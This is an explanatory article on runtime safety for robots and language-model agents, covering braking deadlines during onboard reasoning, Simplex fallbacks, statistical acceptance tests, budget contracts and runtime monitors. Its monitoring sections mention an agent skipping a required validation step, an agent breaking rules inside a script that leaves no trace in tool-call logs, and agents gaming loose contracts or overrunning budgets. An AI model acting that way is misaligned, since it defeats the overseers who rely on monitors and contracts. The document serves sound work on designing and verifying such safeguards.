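Checks on driving plans usually take milliseconds, but a language model running on a robot's own computer may take most of a minute to answer, if it answers at all. In that time a pedestrian could walk to any point in a corridor, so a robot that allowed for every possible movement would have to stop almost at once.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, November 2026) studies how long such a robot can safely continue with its current plan. The simulated building has corridors 3 meters wide, two routes to a goal 25 meters away, and four pedestrians who walk around and never yield. In each mission, the small language model Qwen3-4B reads either a sign that may close a corridor or a delivery request whose destination it has to infer. A graph planner then turns the model's answer into a route.

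The robot follows its current plan until the *staleness deadline*, and then brakes unless it has adopted a new plan. The deadline T_safe is the latest time s among 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 10 seconds such that, if the robot starts braking at s, it satisfies two conditions at every checked moment until it stops:

distance to walls − Δ ≥ φ

distance to pedestrian regions − Δ ≥ 0

Here Δ is the farthest the robot is expected to stray from its predicted path. The floor φ is normally 0. If the robot starts too close to a wall, φ is its starting margin, which is negative, so the robot may move away from the wall but not closer.

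For example, suppose Δ is 0.3 meters and braking at 3.2 seconds would bring the robot within 0.35 meters of a pedestrian region. This distance exceeds Δ by 0.05 meters, so braking at 3.2 seconds passes the check. If braking at 3.4 seconds or later would bring the robot within 0.25 meters, those times fail and the deadline is 3.2 seconds. If no braking time passes the check, the robot brakes immediately.

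Both margins come from a method called *split conformal prediction*. For the pedestrian regions, Iqbal simulated many scenes and recorded the largest prediction error in each, after adjusting for the fact that predictions get worse further ahead. The radius of the regions is large enough to cover all but a chosen fraction δ of these errors. With 99 scenes and δ = 0.05, for instance, it would be the 95th smallest error. A second set of simulations gives Δ in the same way, leaving out a fraction ζ. During a new period of thinking, the pedestrians and the robot all stay within their margins with probability at least

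1 − δ − ζ

This guarantee holds however long the language model takes, because the clock alone triggers the braking. It requires the new situation to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it may fail in a building where people walk differently. It also covers only one period of thinking, so a robot that goes through a thousand of them will probably exceed its margins occasionally.

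The robot can't switch to the new route as soon as the model answers, because checking the route takes time and the robot is still moving. The controller schedules the switch for a fixed delay after the answer and calculates a box of states that should contain the robot at that moment. Each state has four components (two position coordinates, heading and speed), so the box has 16 corners. The controller checks the new route from each corner against the same walls, pedestrian regions and margins. If the check finishes before the scheduled switch and the route passes, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, the old deadline still applies.

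### Testing how much thinking the robot can afford

The deadline limits collisions, but the robot can still take the wrong corridor or arrive late. Iqbal therefore set a maximum rate for each of three failures:

| Failure | What counts | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | Touching a wall or pedestrian while moving, or coming within 10 cm | 3% |
| Wrong decision | Entering a closed corridor or failing a delivery | 5% |
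| Late arrival | Exceeding the time limit or never finishing | 10% |

Each reasoning policy either sets a fixed limit on the model's thinking tokens or uses a rule to choose a limit for each message, based partly on how long the robot can continue before it must brake. Iqbal tested nine policies on two tasks at three computing speeds, with 1,500 missions for each combination, or 81,000 in total. The simulations replayed answers the model had given earlier.

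A low failure rate in 1,500 missions could be due to luck, so Iqbal used an exact binomial test. If n missions failed in a particular way and the maximum rate is γ, the test calculates

p = probability of n or fewer failures in 1,500 missions if the true rate is exactly γ

A policy passes only if p is at most 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, for all three failures. A true rate of 5% would produce 75 wrong decisions on average, and a policy must make 53 or fewer to pass. Seven of the nine policies were fixed in advance. For each task and computing speed, the chance that any unacceptable policy among these seven passes is at most 7 × 0.05/9, or about 3.9%. This bound does not cover the other two policies, which were added later.

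When the model answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of sign missions and 37% of delivery missions. With full reasoning, these rates fell to 1% and 2%. Whether the robot could afford full reasoning depended on the computer:

| Computer | Tokens per second | Immediate answers | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 39 | Too many wrong decisions | Passes |
| Onboard computer, otherwise idle | 10.0 | Too many wrong decisions | Passes |
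| Onboard computer, also processing camera images | 5.9 | Too many wrong decisions | Too many late arrivals |

On the busy onboard computer, the only policy that passed for signs was a fixed limit of 256 tokens, which takes about 43 seconds. For deliveries, all three rules passed because they allotted 640 tokens to nearly every message. That takes about 108 seconds, which is within the 240-second limit for deliveries.

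The robot saved time by continuing to move while it waited for the model's answer. On the desktop with a 256-token limit, this cut late arrivals in sign missions by 64% compared with stopping during each wait. The robot never collided with anything while moving, and no policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions.

Iqbal also ran 600 missions live, with the onboard computer running the language model and controlling a simulated robot in real time, and then replayed each one offline. In 32 missions, the live run, the replay or both recorded a failure. In 24 of those, the two runs agreed on all three kinds of failure. The other eight were all sign missions, and in six of them the language model gave different answers in the two runs.

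The robot also made wrong decisions in 9 of 150 live sign missions (6%) at each of the two load levels. This exceeds the 5% maximum, but 150 missions are too few to show that the true rate does too. The largest difference from the replays was in the checks on new routes. The robot rejected two to seven times as many new routes on the onboard computer, so it stopped more often.

### Whether a stopped robot is safe

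The three failures leave out one kind of collision. A pedestrian walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the 63,000 offline missions with the original seven policies, and in 32% of the live missions. Iqbal recorded these contacts separately, and the deadline formula does not count them because it includes the robot's distance from pedestrians only while the robot is moving. If contacts with a stopped robot had counted as a fourth failure, with the same 10% maximum as late arrivals, the average policy would have failed by a wide margin.

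Leaving them out follows *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019), in which a robot is not at fault if it is standing still when someone runs into it. Roboticists call a similar requirement *passive safety*. A stricter version also requires the robot to stop early enough for others to avoid it, but this would not help with pedestrians who never yield.

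For cars, traffic law can define fault. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls a vehicle *legally safe* if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff see it as an advantage that if their car does collide, its makers can show that someone else broke the rules.

Such definitions are reasonable because no robot can guarantee that nobody will ever run into it. A requirement to avoid all contact would be as impossible to meet as "choose the best action". Iqbal's pedestrians are also unusually careless, since most people walk around a stationary robot. But a definition of fault mainly settles who is responsible, and someone who trips over a robot may be hurt whoever is at fault. A hospital with many visually impaired patients, for example, should also set a limit on contacts with a stopped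 robot.

Where an agent stops also matters. Pek and Althoff's emergency maneuvers can end with the car stopped in a dedicated area, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car steer to the side of the road before stopping. A designer could likewise require a corridor robot to stop next to a wall. Some systems can't stop, so an airplane might circle instead, and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

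### Agents that fall back too often

A robot that never leaves its charging station meets every requirement in the Simplex proof. Mehmood and colleagues point out that "achieving only safety is trivial", because the decision module could reject every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem, about *transparency*. It states that the high-performance controller keeps control at every step if three conditions hold:

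- Every command it proposes leads to a state from which some safe sequence exists.
- The backup controller always finds a safe sequence beginning with that command if there is one.
- The decision module accepts every safe sequence.

Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions, so designers also measure how often the fallback intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS ranked their goals: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single unnecessary maneuver would probably make pilots do so.

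To find out when an automatic recovery would be unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers then decided that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

The three-procedure agent shows how a fallback can change which program is best. Suppose it has a stored default action worth 0.1, which it uses whenever the deadline comes before any procedure has finished. An agent that always uses the default always has an answer but earns only 0.1. Running r2 alone now averages 0.30, because the default adds 0.1 in the half of cases where r2 is too late. Running r1 first averages only 0.27, because it needs the default in just 20% of cases. The two programs tied without a default, so having one makes the slower procedure worth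 the extra risk.

A fallback can also keep a vehicle safe but still let its mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) considers commands that cause no collision but make a vehicle skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

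Tsai and Hariri introduced faulty commands in 108 simulated missions. The vehicle completed 44% of them without a monitor, and also 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. With their own monitor, which looked four steps ahead, it completed 73%. When that monitor looked only one step ahead, the vehicle completed 52%, and the monitor intervened about three times as often. In separate tests without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of the commands it should have accepted.

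The fallback was the weak point. It slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane, but nobody had verified that this was always safe. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 missions that failed despite their monitor. The fallback had taken over in all 30, and in 24 the vehicle had also violated its driving-safety limits. They recommend giving the vehicle a stronger recovery controller and a way to replan its mission.

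## Checking that the requirement is met

Someone who has to accept or reject a vehicle with an unverified fallback, like Tsai and Hariri's, needs evidence for each requirement, and one kind of evidence rarely covers them all. A few thousand test drives can provide evidence that the vehicle meets a limit on late arrivals, but almost none that an accident happens less than once in a million drives.

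### Verifying plans that do not exist yet

Software verification traditionally checks whether a program returns the right output for each input. Foster calls this functional correctness and contrasts it with *behavioral correctness*, which concerns what an agent does over time, relative to its goals and constraints. Behavioral correctness includes safety envelopes, regret bounds, satisficing thresholds and temporal properties, such as eventually answering every high-priority request. Foster also wants a record of causes, so that an investigator can trace a violation to the observations and decisions that led to it.

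Foster defines the safety envelope for an agent with a *policy generator*, such as a language model, that produces plans while the agent is running. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to the next action, and the generator Π may replace π at any time. If S_safe is the set of acceptable states, the agent satisfies the envelope when

every state reachable under any policy that Π may generate lies in S_safe

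An engineer can often check that one fixed policy meets the requirement. For a language model, the engineer would have to check every plan it might produce in response to anything it reads. Foster writes that direct verification "may be intractable, or achievable only vacuously". For example, a proof would be easy but vacuous for a robot with locked wheels, because no plan could move it.

Foster proposes leaving the generator unverified and putting a small trusted mechanism between it and the world to block any action that would break a stated rule. The Simplex switch is one example, and access permissions and spending limits can work the same way. Engineers then have to verify only the mechanism. This does not settle what counts as good enough performance, and Foster lists formal foundations for satisficing correctness among the problems that still need fundamental work.

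### A complete requirement for a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry meals to patients. A language model plans the routes, and a separate monitor checks every movement command. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that an agent's contract describe a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining a task or passing it to a person. For this robot, the acceptable outcomes are delivering the meal, bringing it back, and calling a member of staff. The hospital's requirement has four clauses:

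| Clause | What must hold | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | While moving, the robot never touches a person or enters a stairwell | People walk at most 2 m/s, the sensors detect everyone within 4 m, the brakes and map are reliable, and the timing clause holds | Proof, plus a run-time check of every command |
| Timing | The brakes engage at most 0.2 s after a person comes too close | No other program uses the monitor's processor | Timing analysis |
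| Quality | At least 95% of meals reach the right room within 10 minutes, and someone walks into the stopped robot on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 | Real trips resemble the test trips, and the software is the same | Statistical test |
| Missed deadline | If no checked route is ready when the current one runs out, the robot stops beside a wall and calls staff within 30 s | There is room to stop, and the radio works | Proof for the stop, a run-time timer for the call, and tests in which engineers crash the planner |

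The proof for the envelope clause includes a calculation of how much room the robot needs. Let v be the robot's speed, a its braking, w the speed of a person walking straight toward it, and D the delay before the brakes engage. The robot stops before contact if the gap is at least

(v + w) × D + v² / (2a) + w × v / a

The first term is the distance the robot and the person together cover during the delay, the second is the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. With v = 1 m/s, a = 1 m/s², w = 2 m/s and D = 0.2 s, the gap must be 3.1 meters. At half the speed it is about 1.6 meters, so the robot can pass closer to people by slowing down.

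The timing clause covers the monitor but not the language model. The monitor repeats a short calculation, so engineers can bound its worst-case execution time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports measured times of only microseconds per event for monitors of language-model agents, excluding model and network time. If the language model is late, the missed-deadline clause applies.

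Nobody can prove how often meals will arrive on time, because that depends on elevators, crowds and the language model's mistakes. The quality clause therefore needs a statistical test. This clause prevents the robot from meeting the other clauses by staying parked or calling staff on every trip.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose someone walks into the stopped robot with probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent. The chance of n trips without such a contact is (1 − p)^n. To support a rate below p at 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough clean trips to bring this chance down to 5%:

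n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a limit of one in a thousand, the exact requirement is 2,995 clean trips, which one robot making 60 trips a day would finish in 50 days. For a limit of one in a million, it would take about 137 years, so the envelope clause has to be verified by proof.

The 95% means that a robot whose true rate is one in a thousand or worse passes at most 5% of the time, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being acceptable. If a builder tests twenty versions that are all exactly at the limit, one will pass on average.

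A zero-failure test also rejects most robots that are only moderately better than the limit. A robot with a true rate of one in 2,000 has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a contact, and it would need a rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance. The hospital can allow one contact if it extends the test to about 4,740 trips, which raises the chance of passing for a robot with a rate of one in 2,000 to 32%. The delivery target is much easier to test because the permitted failure rate is 5%. A robot that fails on at most 8 of 300 trips passes at the same level of confidence.

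These calculations assume that the hospital fixes the number of trips in advance. If staff check the results every evening and stop when the results look good, unacceptable robots will pass more often. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a test that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. In the paper's experiments, the test's rate of false passes was at most 4.71%.

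Trials must also be independent. If 3,000 simulated trips replay 100 situations 30 times each, and the robot always does the same thing in the same situation, the hospital has only 100 independent trials. These support a rate below about 3%.

### When the trips or the software change

Bhardwaj and colleagues state which mix of missions, model versions and connections between agents each certificate covers. The certificate does not apply if any of these change.

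Suppose only 30 of the robot's 3,000 clean test trips went through a crowded lobby. Those 30 trips are only enough evidence that the contact rate in crowds is below about 10%. If the hospital then moves its kitchen and half of all trips cross the lobby, the overall rate could be nearly 5%, about fifty times the limit. A designer can prepare for moderate changes with a longer test. If no kind of trip becomes more than three times as common as in the test, the overall failure rate can at most triple, so 9,000 clean trips would be enough. This bound doesn't cover kinds of trips that were missing from the test.

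Statistical evidence from testing one version of the language model doesn't carry over to the next, even if the new version is better on average. If the vendor updates the model every month, a 50-day test on one robot can't finish before the next version arrives. The hospital could test with several robots at once, run simulations or keep an old version for longer.

The envelope proof still holds after the update because it applies to any command the language model might give, but the timing analysis holds only if the new model does not run on the monitor's processor.

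### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Engineers often check the parts of a system separately. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part has a contract with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this rule for two components M₁ and M₂:

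if M₁ guarantees q whenever p holds, and M₂ always guarantees p, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee q

One example applies the rule to a small rover that must never run out of power. Its mission planner sends it back to the last charging station when the battery is low. The planner assumes that the return trip uses no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. If the battery holds 100 units, the rover must therefore turn back before it has used more than 50. The navigation system's high-performance controller doesn't guarantee this assumption, but its backup controller does, so the system must switch to the backup at the same moment the planner sends the rover back. If the components switched independently, the rover could run out of power.

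Phan and colleagues assume that components take negligible time to run. The three-procedure agent shows what can go wrong when this assumption doesn't hold. Run alone, r1 gives some answer within 2.5 seconds, as the timing clause requires, and r2 gives an answer worth at least 0.5 within 5 seconds, as the quality clause requires. If they share one machine, no order of running them meets both clauses. Each procedure's contract depends on the unstated assumption that the machine starts on it immediately. An engineer who writes this assumption down can easily see the conflict before anyone runs the program.

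The hospital could make a similar mistake with a new vision program that detects more people but raises the delay D from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. At full speed, the robot would then need a gap of 4.0 meters instead of 3.1. If the monitor still brakes at 3.1 meters, the robot can hit someone, even though its vision has improved and its monitor works as before.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) argue in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* that late messages between correctly working components are a central danger in such systems. They propose enforcing timing and authorization rules in programmable hardware but have not built a prototype.

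An assumption can also fail while the agent is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that must keep refunds within an authorized limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid information about the limit. If the service fails, the monitor marks the contract as idle. An idle contract requires nothing of the agent, so the designer must separately specify what the agent should do then. The hospital could require the robot to stop if its camera is blocked, as it must when a route is late.

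Suppose four agents work in sequence and each meets its contract on 75% of missions. If their failures are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives a 32% chance that all four succeed. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the missions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption that agents fail independently in an experiment with 18,000 two-agent missions. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one did. This overlap helps when every agent in a sequence must succeed, because fewer missions contain a failure, but it makes a second agent a poor safeguard against the first one's failures. If two agents each fail on 10% of missions and only one needs to succeed, the mission fails 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but about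 9.5% of the time with a 90% overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company brought no clear further benefit.

A designer can measure how often the agents succeed together instead of guessing whether their successes are independent. For one four-stage system, measurements of single agents and pairs supported a lower bound of 25% on the success rate. Adding measurements of groups of three raised the lower bound to 41%.

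### Contracts that limit spending

For agents that use paid services, the envelope often includes a budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 confirmed budget overruns between 2023 and 2026. These cases came from a search for overruns, so their number does not show how common overruns are.

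Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven parts: the inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. They tested it on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Agents with a contract had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while those without one had up to six rounds and no token limit.

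Average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and its variance fell by a factor of 525. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop. The contract also changed several things at once, so the token limit alone may not explain the reduction in token use.

In another test, Ye and Tan gave agents 50 logic puzzles under three contracts, each allowing more time and reasoning effort than the last. The agents solved 70% with a limit of 30 seconds, 76% with 60 seconds and 86% with 90 seconds. A user can therefore choose a quality threshold and a time limit together.

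The budget monitor can stop an agent too late, because it counts the tokens used in a call to the language model only after the call ends. In one of 50 trials with three cooperating agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A stricter monitor could set a maximum length for every call and block any call whose maximum exceeds the remaining budget. It would then act while it could still prevent a violation, as the Simplex switch does.

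Budgets can also fail when agents delegate. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget, and B spends it. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two, even though each step seemed reasonable given the information available to the program that took it.

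Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping A's unit reserved until there is proof of what happened to the payment. They prove that the total then stays within the budget if every payment passes through a trusted gateway. But some money may stay locked forever if nobody can find out whether a payment went through.

### Monitoring language-model agents

Many rules depend on more than the current action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. The agent skips this step, but each tool call looks normal on its own and the final output passes its format check.

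VIGIL records the agent's tool calls and, before each new one, checks whether the whole history, including that call, would still obey the rules. On 152 labeled runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues also applied it to 216 runs of tools from companies including NVIDIA and confirmed violations in 34.

General-purpose rules do less well. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checked recorded runs against five such rules, including one that required approval before any irreversible action. The monitor flagged about 70% of harmful runs, but also 29.3% of harmless ones. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor mostly flagged risky kinds of action, whether or not anyone had approved them.

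False alarms at that rate would overwhelm a human reviewer. If one run in a thousand is harmful, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues consider these rules suitable for choosing runs to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

A monitor can require an agent to prove that an action is safe, and then only has to check the proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to attach a formal proof to every tool call, showing that the call will keep to the contract whatever happens in the outside world. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the agent does the difficult work, and nobody has to trust its reasoning. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions then hold at every moment, even if the agent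 is malicious. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has no other way to act and that the contract's models of its tools are accurate.

### Goals that nobody can state precisely

A monitor can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it and the monitor can observe a coming violation in time to stop it. Li and colleagues cite Fred Schneider's result that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The most important goals are often vague ones, such as treating patients kindly or booking a hotel that a family will like. A critic could therefore object that monitors prevent only the failures that are easiest to describe.

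Many useful rules are easy to state. *Agentproof* (2026) examined 15 practical safety policies for agents, all of which were safety properties in a simple temporal logic. Adding a deadline also turns many liveness properties into safety properties. For example, "the meal eventually arrives" becomes "the meal arrives within 10 minutes".

Without such a rule, an agent can complete fewer missions. When a trained neural network chose the commands for Tsai and Hariri's vehicle, the vehicle completed 25% of 36 simulated missions with the driving-safety monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

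A monitor that approves or blocks single actions is unsuited to some requirements, even precise ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that simple temporal logic cannot express a limit on a rate over a period of time. A more expressive language can, but the hospital still has to count late meals over the whole period, because one late meal does not violate a 95% target.

For vague goals, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may book a hotel only if the expert rates it at least 7 out of 10. The agent cannot ask again to get a better rating. The monitor can enforce this rule exactly, but the rule only covers the rating, and a hotel could write its description to impress the model.

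Ciliberto and colleagues divide the remaining problem into two conditions. *Fidelity* means that the monitor's records match the world, and *adequacy* means that the parties would accept any situation that satisfies the contract. VIGIL, for example, monitors only tool calls, so an agent could break a rule inside a script without leaving a trace in its records. A travel contract may be inadequate if it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent looking for the cheapest trip that satisfies the contract might well find a flight and a hotel on different dates, which would make the trip unusable.

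Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having another agent look for such trips before anyone signs. This may find many gaps, but they have not tested it, and it cannot show that none are left.

Requiring a proof can also make an agent too slow. If it cannot find one in time, it does not take the action. A travel agent can usually wait, but a moving robot needs a fallback that engineers have already verified. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend reporting completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls.

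If the hospital also wants its robot not to frighten patients, it can ask patients to rate a sample of trips and require 95% of the ratings to be acceptable. This tests a vague goal statistically, without a formal definition of fear. But the hospital gets the ratings only after the trips, so it can use them to decide whether to withdraw a frightening robot, not to protect the first patients who meet it.
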